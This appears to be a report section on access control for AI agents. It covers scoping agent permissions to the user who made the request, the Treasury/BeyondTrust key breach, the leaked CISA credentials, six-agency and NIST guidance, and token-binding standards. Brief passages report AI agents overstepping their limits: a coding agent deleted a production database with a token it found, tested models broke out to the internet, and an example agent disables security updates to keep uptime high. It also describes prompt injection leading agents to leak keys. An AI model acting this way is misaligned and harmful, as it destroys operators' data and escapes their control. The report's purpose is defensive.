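| Operation | Agent's role | Engineer's role | Agent working for the engineer | Analyst's role | Agent working for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the live service's logs | allows | allows | succeeds | allows | succeeds |
| Restart a live server | allows | allows | succeeds | no permission | fails |
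| Delete the test environment | allows | allows | succeeds | no permission | fails |
| Delete the live environment | no permission | allows | fails | no permission | fails |

The engineer can still delete the live environment directly, subject to whatever approval the agency requires, but not through the agent. If an administrator gives the analyst that permission by mistake, the last cell still reads "fails", because both roles would have to wrongly allow the deletion before the agent could carry it out. In the Cost Explorer case, one role was too broad and nothing else limited the agent.

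AWS has no setting that computes this overlap from two roles. A customer can build it by having a trusted service request a session in the agent's role and pass a session policy that lists the engineer's permissions. The agent must not be able to request the session itself, because it could leave out the policy. The service also has to keep the list current as people change jobs.

Another approach is to send both identities with the request. In AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, the agent exchanges the user's login token for a new one that names both the agent and the user, without taking on the user's credentials. The services that receive the agent's requests can then check what that user may do. In an example in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026), sales and finance staff share one agent, and the database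 returns only records belonging to the requester's department. The protection depends on each service's check. AWS's document search example relies on a filter in the application, and the company recommends separate document stores with their own IAM policies where customers need stricter isolation.

The logs should also record both the engineer and the agent. AWS's sample record of a call through one of its managed MCP servers lists the developer's role as the caller and the server in another field. An investigator can see that the call came through the server only if the customer has switched on the more detailed type of logging, and even then cannot see which agent made it. If Kiro bypassed those servers and used the command line under the engineer's role, AWS's log alone could not show whether Kiro or the engineer had issued the deletion.

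With separate identities, the benefits agency could name the role "agent-role-claims-maintenance" and attach the engineer's staff number as a session tag, a label set when the session starts. The tag appears in the log entry for the session's start, and the session name links that entry to every later call.

Some agents have no requester. Kiro's operations team uses one that starts investigating when an alarm goes off. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes it delivering a diagnosis within 14 minutes of an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Without a requester's role to limit the agent, its own role has to be safe by itself. The limits this requires rarely get in the way of this job, because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information and the engineer on call decides what to do. An agent whose job is to make changes would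 run into the limits far more often.

The overlap is also harder to maintain when an agent works across several companies' systems. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that large organisations will need to govern agents across different clouds and applications as one environment, and that the industry has not fully solved this.

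AWS recommends an organisation-wide policy that stops any role tagged as an agent's from taking on a role meant for people. But the policy applies only to roles with that tag, so it doesn't stop a coding agent on a developer's own computer from signing requests with the engineer's saved credentials. To prevent this, the organisation has to run the agent where it can't access those credentials.

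## The US Treasury breach, December 2024: a static key opens government systems

If an agent can read a credential, an intruder can steal it. In late 2024, intruders stole a single key from BeyondTrust, a US company that sells access management software, and used it to get into workstations at the US Treasury. No AI agent was involved, so it is easier to see how much of the damage came from the key itself.

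### From a supplier's AWS account to Treasury's computers

Treasury's Departmental Offices, which are its headquarters, used a BeyondTrust cloud service called Remote Support. It lets a technician view and control a colleague's computer remotely to fix a problem. BeyondTrust runs the servers, and each customer has its own copy of the service, called an instance.

The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes BeyondTrust's findings. The attackers exploited a zero-day, a flaw with no available fix, in another company's application to gain access to an online "asset" in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. There they obtained an infrastructure API key that worked against a separate AWS account, in which BeyondTrust ran Remote Support. BeyondTrust did not name the application. Its description does not specify whether the key was in a file, in a program's memory or in another service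 that the asset could query.

Companies divide their systems among several AWS accounts partly to contain break-ins. Here the division failed because a key to the second account was accessible from the first.

BeyondTrust wrote in its 8 December bulletin, quoted in TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*, that the key "allowed for password resets of local application accounts". The support service stores the passwords for local accounts itself, so the customer's own login system is not involved. The attackers could set a new password on a real account, sign in with it and open a support session. They did not have to forge logins, unlike the intruders who did so in 2023 with a signing key stolen from Microsoft.

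The sign-in and the support session are partly inferred. In its letter to Congress, the Treasury Department (2024) wrote only that the stolen key let the attackers override the service's security, connect to certain workstations and open unclassified documents. If the attackers did sign in as a technician, the support software then worked as designed, because it gives remote control to anyone who does so.

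BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its products during the investigation. According to NHI Management Group, the company did not tell the news site BleepingComputer whether the attackers had used them. The theft, as BeyondTrust describes it, would not have required either flaw.

### What the intruders reached

Investigators initially found roughly 100 compromised computers, as Claims Journal's *Computers of Senior US Treasury Leaders Accessed in Hack* (2025) reported. Two weeks later the count was above 400. According to a Treasury report cited in CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025), the intruders also obtained employees' usernames and passwords and more than 3,000 files. They concentrated on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs and did not get into the department's email or classified systems.

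One of the computers belonged to the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, and others belonged to two senior deputies. The intruders opened fewer than 50 files on Yellen's machine, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in US Treasury Breach* (2025). NHI Management Group lists the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US sanctions, among the offices affected.

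The breach affected seventeen Remote Support customers. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, found no indication that they included any federal agency other than Treasury. GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that the attack did not affect BeyondTrust's FedRAMP instances, which are authorised under the federal government's approval programme for cloud services. If so, Treasury's headquarters must have been using the commercial version, and this key would not have worked on the separate government version.

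The dates below come from Treasury's letter, the BeyondTrust bulletin, Cybersecurity Dive and, for the start of the intrusion, prosecutors cited by The Record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About September 2024 | Intruders enter Treasury's systems |
| 2 December | BeyondTrust detects unusual activity on one customer's instance |
| 5 December | BeyondTrust finds that several customers are affected, revokes the key and suspends their instances |
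| 8 December | BeyondTrust notifies Treasury and publishes its bulletin |
| 30 December | Treasury informs Congress of a "major incident" |

If the intruders used the key from the start, it gave them access for two to three months. Treasury learned of the theft six days after BeyondTrust first noticed something unusual, and by then the key no longer worked.

Treasury's letter attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group, an accusation that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called "unwarranted and groundless" (Fortune, 2025). On 17 January 2025 the department imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker. *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (Treasury Department, 2025) describes Yin as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. In March the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against Yin and others over a wider series of intrusions,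 and officials told reporters that the servers used against Treasury belonged to an account Yin controlled. The server account is the most specific evidence officials have made public, but it is stronger evidence of who carried out the attack than of who ordered it.

### Would an expiry date have helped?

The key's age is not public, and a 90-day rotation schedule might not have replaced it during the intrusion. A one-hour expiry would probably have stopped the attackers if the key, like PocketOS's token, was left over from an old job. But if the asset used the key in its daily work, it would have needed a new one every hour, and the attackers could have taken each of those too.

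Password resets cause a further problem, because the new password keeps working after the key that set it expires. An hour is long enough to reset an account on each of 17 instances. This is presumably one reason BeyondTrust suspended the affected instances as well as revoking the key.

### Binding a key to a network or a machine

A thief usually wants to use a stolen key from their own computer, and binding is meant to prevent that. The simpler form ties the key to a network. The service refuses any request from an address that is not on an approved list, even if the key is correct. On AWS, an administrator can write this as a condition in a policy. It is easy to set up, but somebody has to update the list as servers change. Machines behind one gateway often share an outside address, so an intruder on any of them may pass the check.

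Binding a credential to a machine is stricter. The machine creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one in a security chip that never releases it, and registers the public one with the service. The chip signs each request with the private key, and the service verifies the signature with the public key. An intruder who copies every file on the disk can't sign requests elsewhere, but one who controls the machine can use the chip to sign them for as long as that control lasts.

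How much either form of binding would have helped at BeyondTrust depends on whether the compromised asset was supposed to use the key. If it wasn't, binding the key to the right machine would have made it unusable from the asset. A network binding would have done the same, provided that the asset was outside the approved range. If the asset was a legitimate user of the key, the attackers could have sent their requests through it. But they would have had to maintain their access to BeyondTrust's account for the whole operation, and closing the original hole would have stopped them from using the key.

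### Narrower powers and separate keys

Removing the key's ability to reset passwords would have been the most reliable limit, because it would have worked wherever the key was stored and however long it lasted. The attackers would have needed another way into the customers' instances. Aembit, which sells an alternative to static keys, also says BeyondTrust should have tightly controlled password resets in particular.

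A supplier may still need to reset passwords for customers who have locked themselves out. BeyondTrust could have used a separate credential for resets and required the customer to confirm each one. An intruder with the infrastructure key would then have had to steal the second credential and get the customer to confirm the reset.

A separate key for each customer would have reduced the number of victims, but only if BeyondTrust had stored the keys in different places, because an attacker who found seventeen keys in one folder could use them all. Even then, Treasury would have been protected only if the attackers had failed to find its key, and they seem to have been particularly interested in Treasury.

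Treasury could not have set any of these limits itself, because the key belonged to its supplier. An agency that narrows all its own roles can still be breached through the credentials of any company with access to its machines.

### Government keys in public view

The attackers who breached BeyondTrust needed a previously unknown flaw to get their key, but keys to CISA's own systems were publicly available between November 2025 and May 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. An employee of Nightwing, a government contractor, had created a public repository called "Private-CISA". One file contained administrative credentials for three accounts in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate regions for US government work, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. The employee had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks users from publishing secrets.

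Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, tested the keys and told The Stack that they gave full administrative access to storage, servers and the secrets manager, a service that holds further keys. An outsider with a valid credential could get in despite GovCloud's separation from the commercial regions.

By 13 May GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, had sent nine emails to the address attached to the files and received no reply. Its researchers reached CISA on 15 May, and the repository went offline that evening, 183 days after its creation. The AWS keys kept working for another 48 hours.

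The AWS keys may not have been public for all of that time. Dylan Ayrey, the creator of the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the most serious exposures seem to date from late April. Even three weeks is a long time because, according to Ayrey, attackers watch GitHub's live feed of public changes for new keys.

Another key in the repository stayed valid longer. It belonged to an automated program with access to all of CISA's code on GitHub, and it could change the settings of every repository. Ayrey, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, describes using it successfully on 20 May, five days after the repository went offline. Someone had revoked it by the next day. By Ayrey's count, CISA had to carry out more than ten separate replacement procedures, involving at least six suppliers, because of this one leak. Six of the leaked tokens had expiry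 dates, but the earliest was in November 2026.

Firewalls gave some protection. Ayrey could not test the credential for a log-collection system because the system was behind a firewall. A thief on the open internet would have had the same difficulty, but a thief with administrative control of the AWS accounts might have found a way in.

CISA later reported in a review of the incident that the leak did not reveal any data about the agency's customers or missions, and that nobody used the credentials "outside of CISA's environments". The second claim is hard to reconcile with Caturegli's tests, unless it means that nobody used the credentials to reach systems beyond CISA's own. CISA also acknowledged that replacing the keys took longer than expected.

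CISA's delay was not unusual. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that 74% were still valid a month later. The company sells tools for finding such secrets, but the CISA case fits its observation that people often remove the file without disabling the key.

Keys to AI services leak in the same way. On 13 July 2025 an employee of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting department, published a script called "agent.py" that contained a key to at least 52 of xAI's language models. The employee's repository soon disappeared, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the leak the next day. In an earlier case, GitGuardian warned an xAI employee on 2 March 2025 about a leaked key to the company's private models, and the key was still valid on 30 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Neither report describes anyone reaching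 government data through these keys.

### From thieves to agents

An agent running on BeyondTrust's compromised asset might have had access to the infrastructure key without exploiting any flaw. Code repositories, where coding agents do most of their work, can expose keys in the same way. CISA's review found secrets in the agency's private repositories too, and an agent assigned to fix a bug in one of them could have read any keys stored there.

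Binding a key to a machine or network is less useful against an agent's mistakes than against theft. It helps if a prompt injection causes an agent to send the key to an outsider, because the outsider can't use it. But an agent normally runs on the approved machine and inside the approved network, so binding PocketOS's token to the computer where the coding agent found it would not have saved the database.

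Unlike the agents at PocketOS and Amazon, the Treasury intruders had a plan, apparently chose their targets, and went unnoticed for months because they mostly read files. Detecting misuse early and revoking the key helps a great deal against intruders like these. BeyondTrust revoked the key three days after the first sign of trouble, which would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

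## What six national cyber security agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, CISA (2026) announced advice on AI agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations, among other things, to replace static, long-lived secrets. The "Private-CISA" repository stayed online for another two weeks after the announcement.

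The agencies' main advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs. Design and configuration risks come from a weak set-up. Behaviour risks include an agent meeting its goal in a harmful way, for example by turning off security updates to maximise uptime. Structural risks arise when connected agents and tools pass errors to one another. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards what caused an action.

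### Risks from excess privilege

In the agencies' main example, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The audit logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

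The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same fault as in Tymshare's compiler. Narrower access would have kept the attacker out of the email and the contracts. It would have protected the payments less, because the agent needs permission to approve purchases to do its job. Protecting them would also require something like a spending limit or a second approval for new suppliers.

Agents are often given excess access for convenience. The agencies mention a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The problem spreads when one agent fully trusts another, because an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can influence both.

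Stolen identities have a similar effect. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, which are easier to steal if an organisation never changes them, shares one among several agents or protects them badly. Detection tools flag unusual behaviour, so they may miss an intruder who uses an agent's identity to do what that agent normally does.

### Permissions checked only at start-up

Some systems decide an agent's permissions at start-up and reuse that decision for as long as the agent runs. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent includes a scheduling component from an outside company, and the organisation grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the saved decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker can then move on to the agents that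 handle billing and refunds.

AWS's IAM checks every API call against the policies that apply to it, so this fault is more likely in software that runs on top of the cloud. For example, a support platform might check an employee's rights at login, then make every later call under its own broad role. IAM would check those calls against the platform's permissions, not the employee's.

### Controls grouped by what they stop

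| Problem | Controls the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Someone impersonates an agent or steals its credential | a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, a trusted registry, fresh proof before each privileged call |
| Someone alters the agent's software | attestation that the code is unmodified |
| Access outlasts the task | credentials that expire with the job, just-in-time credentials for privileged actions |
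| An earlier permission no longer fits | a central decision on each request |
| An agent widens its own access | a ban on agents changing their own privileges |
| A permitted action does serious damage | human approval for high-impact actions |

A cryptographic identity is a key or certificate that belongs to only one agent. The registry lists each approved agent with its roles, and services reject any agent or key that is missing from it. Operators should also compare the registry with the agents that are running, which might reveal forgotten ones, like the unused chatbots with live credentials that Token Security found.

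A registry works only if services stop accepting a credential from whoever holds it. PocketOS's agent used the founder's token, and Railway's API did not check who was presenting it. Fresh proof addresses this by requiring the agent to sign each privileged request with a private key. This method has much the same limits as binding a key to a machine.

For attestation, the machine or platform computes and signs a fingerprint of the agent's software, and the service compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This detects tampering with the program but not prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive as ordinary input to unmodified software.

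The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete, which can be much stricter than a fixed time limit. If a ten-minute job runs under a 12-hour session, the credential stays usable for 11 hours and 50 minutes longer than necessary. With just-in-time credentials, an agent cannot perform a privileged action until it requests access for a specific need. This would have helped in the Cost Explorer case only if a person or rule would have refused Kiro's request, because a system that grants every request automatically adds little more than a log entry.

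Deciding each request centrally fixes the start-up problem, provided the decision service can identify the requester and the task. Every agent then depends on that service. The agencies advise that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when uncertain, but they don't say what should happen if the service fails.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges also covers delegation. An agent may pass its powers to another agent without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom. On AWS, a permission boundary can enforce part of this, as in the first section's example, where it blocked the attempt to create a role.

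The agencies ask for human approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In one scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

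The agencies suggest that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve any action with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weaker evidence than agreement among people if the agents run on the same model and read the same material, because one well-written prompt injection could get all of them to approve.

### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes controls

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk work, but later explain how to approve the deletion of critical records, which isn't a low-risk task. They also acknowledge at the outset that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

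This is partly because a low-risk task can lead to high-risk actions. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it deleted the production database. The agencies want mechanisms to prevent an agent from moving on to riskier activities by itself. A control on deletions does this even if nobody asks the agent to delete anything.

The agencies also expect organisations to give agents more access and autonomy in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice on 24 July, after OpenAI models under test had reached Hugging Face's systems. The models got onto the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Despite the incident, the directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting agents, starting with lower-risk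 uses.

The six agencies give no test for when an organisation can move to the next stage. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no thresholds. For now, a government department that lets an agent change a live benefits database is going beyond what the agencies recommend, however many of their controls it has adopted.

The agencies describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, which organisations should secure within existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. But they also warn that governance designed for people does not always apply to agents.

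Both can be true, because the technical controls are separate from the assumptions about users. An expiring credential works the same way for an engineer, a nightly script or an agent, but annual access reviews and approval rules like Amazon's work much better for people than for agents. Organisations can keep most of their existing tools, though they need to look again at any rule that depends on a person's habits or restraint.

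The advice is not law. The agencies say that it is general, that it is not legal advice, and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

### Rules that already bind US agencies

US federal agencies have binding rules on access. The main source is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies must select controls from it for each system according to how much harm a failure of that system could do. FedRAMP applies selections from the same catalogue to companies that sell cloud services to the government.

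AC-6, on least privilege, is one of the three controls that matter most for agents. It limits users and the programs acting for them to the access their assigned tasks require, and it applies to systems rated moderate or high. An agent is a program acting for a user, so a federal agency that gives an agent full administrative rights on one of these systems for a small job is probably already breaching AC-6.

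AC-5 requires separation of duties, which means dividing sensitive work so that no one person controls all of it. The organisation identifies the duties to separate and sets up access to keep them separate. The control refers to the duties of individuals, and it is unclear under that wording whether an agent and the engineer who runs it count as two parties. They should count as one, because otherwise an engineer could request a change and have their own agent approve it.

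IA-5 covers passwords, keys and other credentials. An organisation must protect them and replace them at intervals it largely chooses, so a 90-day key can comply. At the moderate and high levels, FedRAMP adds a rule against leaving unencrypted static credentials in applications or stored files. The rule is meant to prevent files like those in "Private-CISA".

FedRAMP approves the provider's service, but the customer agency writes the roles for its own staff and agents. An agent in an approved cloud can therefore still have far too much access, just as CISA's leaked keys gave full administrative control of accounts in GovCloud.

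NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but both were proposals when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. The only discussion draft on the page is for predictive AI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

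### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is also studying how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. It also asked how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, and whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

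In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to describe common mistakes, including static keys left in configuration files and "orphaned credentials" that an agent can find and use, as happened at PocketOS. It recommends short-lived, tightly scoped tokens, and methods that require the sender of a token to prove it holds a matching private key.

NIST is warier of human approval than the six agencies are. Like AWS, it warns that people who get constant requests start approving them by reflex, a habit that attackers already exploit with repeated login prompts. A person could instead approve a "flight plan" of actions in advance. People can combine the two approaches by approving ordinary steps as a plan and reviewing high-impact actions one at a time.

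On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its plans, so that a prompt injection that changes the plans doesn't also change the permissions. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

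A practice guide with worked examples will follow. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as seeking comments, and the centre now reviews them on a rolling basis. The concept paper's possible examples are office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. Deployment comes closest to running production systems, but none of the three is specifically about an agent that operates infrastructure.

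On 17 February, NIST launched a related programme that aims to produce voluntary guidelines. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* is therefore premature in describing the programme as the point where agent risk became a matter of regulatory compliance.

The ten incident response practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and they include least-privilege access and security controls designed in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the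 recommended monitoring covers the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, but not identities or API tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters because a record of which token made the call at PocketOS, and from where, would have been some of the most useful evidence.

### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST wants to build on standards that organisations already use, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. *Securing the Agentic State* (2026) argues that agents need something new. Members of a working group at ATARC, a US body that brings together government and technology companies, wrote the paper in a personal capacity, and it is not official guidance.

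They object that OAuth's permissions are too coarse. OAuth can express "read data", but not "read quarterly budget reports from Finance, last 90 days". They recommend decentralised identifiers, which a service can verify cryptographically without asking a central authority. These would be used within a federal system that has a shared registry and lets each agency run its own policies. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. If services support the extension, coarse permissions alone are not a reason to replace OAuth.

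ATARC's members also argue that agents will overwhelm current systems, because 1,000 agents can generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times as many as human users generate. That averages about 86 events a second, which an ordinary web service can handle, although peaks would be higher and some older government systems might struggle. Several of the group's leaders work for companies that sell identity products.

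The group is more convincing on what an agent's identity should contain. Existing systems identify which program is running, but an agent's identity should also include whose authority it acts under, for what purpose and for how long. When an agent hands work to another agent, the permissions should only get narrower, and revoking the first agent's access should immediately revoke the second's. An organisation could pursue these aims with either set of standards.

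The aims have broad international support. Researchers, AI companies and officials from countries including the US and China, who met in Singapore in May 2026, made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. It should always be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Credentials should be narrow in scope, limited in time and impossible for the agent to transfer. Services could then verify whom they are dealing with, investigators could attribute actions, and operators could intervene when something goes wrong. The group also noted that an agent may still be running after the session of the person who authorised it has ended, so organisations need to decide whether its credentials expire then.

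### What is in force and what is missing

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 controls on privilege, duties and credentials | in force | binding on federal agencies, and on cloud providers through FedRAMP |
| Six-agency guidance | published | voluntary |
| Singapore principle of traceable identity | published | voluntary |
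| Practices for incidents in training and testing | published | voluntary |
| NIST's ten tenets | published as a blog post | none |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | draft | none |
| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | proposed | none yet |
| NCCoE practice guide | planned | none yet |

The binding rules are therefore the most general ones, and the detailed advice on agents is optional. A US agency could still bind itself and its suppliers to much of that advice by writing it into internal policies and contracts.

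None of these documents sets a maximum session length for an agent. The six agencies want credentials to expire when the job ends, but they don't specify who or what decides when it has ended. They also want every agent in a registry, although some agents create helpers that exist for only a few seconds. An organisation would have to register each helper automatically before it acts, or treat it as part of its parent and lose some traceability.

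All the documents that address access call for minimum permissions, but none gives a method for working out that minimum from a particular approved change request. This is the largest gap in the guidance. Two engineers who follow AC-6 and the six agencies' advice could write quite different policies for restarting the same database server, and they would have no standard to check either policy against.

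## Short-lived identities and split roles in a government cloud

A program that no longer uses a static key must still prove its identity before a cloud platform will issue it a temporary credential. The platform that started the program usually confirms that identity, so the program never stores a password or other secret in place of the key.

### How a program proves who it is

Suppose a benefits agency runs a maintenance agent on a server in its cloud account. The platform created the server, so it already has a record of which account owns it and which software image it started from. When the agent requests access, an identity service on the platform checks these facts and identifies the requesting process. This form of attestation establishes where a program is running and who deployed it. The six agencies recommend a different form, which checks the program's code.

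The identity service then signs a short statement of what it found. In SPIFFE, the statement is a certificate or token that contains a name such as "spiffe://benefits.example/portal/maintenance-agent". In OpenID Connect, which many websites use for their "sign in with" buttons, it is a token with a few standard fields.

| Field | Example | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | identity.benefits.example | it trusts this issuer, and the signature matches the issuer's public key |
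| Subject | portal/maintenance-agent | the requested role accepts this program |
| Audience | the token service | the issuer meant the statement for this receiver |
| Expiry | five minutes from now | the statement is still valid |

The agent sends the statement to a token service, such as AWS's STS. If every check passes, the token service returns a temporary credential for one role, and the agent repeats the process when that credential expires. The identity service's private signing key usually remains as a long-lived secret, but the agent can't read it. An intruder who steals that key can pose as any program the identity service issues statements for.

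The method also works between providers. Microsoft's engineering notes *Google Cloud Federation* cover programs on Google's cloud that identify themselves through SPIFFE and exchange that identity for a Microsoft token. An agency that uses several clouds can thus avoid storing one provider's keys in another's cloud.

If PocketOS's hosting company had worked this way, the coding agent would have found no token in a file. But an agent that can run commands may be able to request a credential as the legitimate program does. On AWS, any process on a server can normally get the temporary credentials of the server's role from a local address. A team should therefore keep powerful roles off any machine where an agent can run commands.

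### Keeping the requester's identity

An agent that works for several people can show whose request it is carrying out by exchanging that user's token for one that names both the user and the agent, as AWS's guidance describes. RFC 8693, the standard for OAuth token exchange, calls the user the subject of the new token and the agent the actor.

The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user, so the requests appear in the log as the user's own.

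If the agent passes the job to a second agent, another token exchange can add the second agent's name and keep the first's. Under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A restriction on the first agent can therefore lapse at the handover unless the token service also narrows the new token's permissions.

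Microsoft uses the same arrangement for agents that act for a signed-in user. Its Conditional Access feature lets administrators set conditions for access. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, policies aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the user is the token's subject. If an administrator tries to block an agent with such a policy, the agent may still work for users.

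### Making stolen tokens harder to use

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth standard, ties a token to a key pair like the one used to bind a credential to a machine. The token service puts a fingerprint of the program's public key into the token. With every later request, the program sends a short statement, signed with its private key, that gives the request type, web address, time and a unique number. A thief who copies only the token can't produce this signature.

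Mutual TLS does something similar with certificates, which the program and the service show each other when they open a connection. It works less well when traffic passes through a gateway, because the gateway ends that connection and opens another. With DPoP, the gateway can forward the signed statement along with the request.

DPoP's signature doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as which firewall port to open, and a hijacked agent can still sign whatever it sends.

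A program signs each AWS request, and the signature covers the request's contents. But the signing secret is an ordinary string of characters, so a thief who copies it and the session token can sign requests from another machine until the session expires, unless a policy restricts where requests come from.

### Agent identities from Google, Microsoft and AWS

Google's design closely follows the mechanism above. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a service that gives each agent its own SPIFFE name and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Administrators grant roles directly to that name. Developers can't create long-lived keys for it, and by default its tokens for Google's own services work only with the agent's certificate. Agents use mutual TLS to reach Google and add DPoP for systems beyond Google's agent gateway.

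Outside services often accept only an API key or an ordinary OAuth token, as Railway does. Google stores these in a credential vault, and the agent retrieves them when it needs them. When an agency uses both the gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product, the gateway decrypts users' credentials without exposing them to the agent. In other setups, a prompt injection could presumably get an agent to reveal a key it has retrieved.

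Microsoft separates the credential from the permissions. In Entra, its identity service, each agent identity belongs to a blueprint, a template for agents of the same kind. The identity has the permissions but no credential, and the blueprint has the credential. Microsoft's *Agent identity* sets out the steps for Foundry, the company's platform for building agents:

1. The hosting service authenticates to Entra as the blueprint.
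2. Entra issues a token for one particular agent.
3. The hosting service exchanges it for a token that works with one destination, such as Azure Storage.
4. It sends that token with the agent's request, and the destination checks which roles the agent has.

The blueprint can authenticate with a stored static secret, a certificate or an identity that Azure manages. Microsoft recommends the managed identity for production because it leaves no secret in the blueprint's settings. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found in tests that anyone who has the blueprint's credential may be able to act as every agent under it.

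When a blueprint comes from a supplier, the supplier keeps the blueprint's credential in its own directory. Anyone with that credential can sign in to the customer's directory as the blueprint and create agents there. Those agents may inherit permissions the customer approved for the blueprint. Treasury faced a similar risk when BeyondTrust lost control of its key.

Microsoft says one benefit of the new identities is that they keep agents away from critical security roles. Microsoft blocks agents from holding Global Administrator, the most powerful directory role. But when Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 different API permissions, Microsoft blocked only 97. Compass Security classed six of the permitted ones as dangerous. It also found no restriction on Azure's resource roles, including Owner, which gives full control of the resources it covers.

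An administrator who looks up only the agent won't see the permissions it inherits from its blueprint. Microsoft also says that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, so an investigator has to look up each ID. Yet Microsoft's *Agent service principals* lists "agent-specific audit entries" among the features that set agents apart from ordinary program accounts. The two pages may refer to different logs, and an agency should test what it can reconstruct before relying on either.

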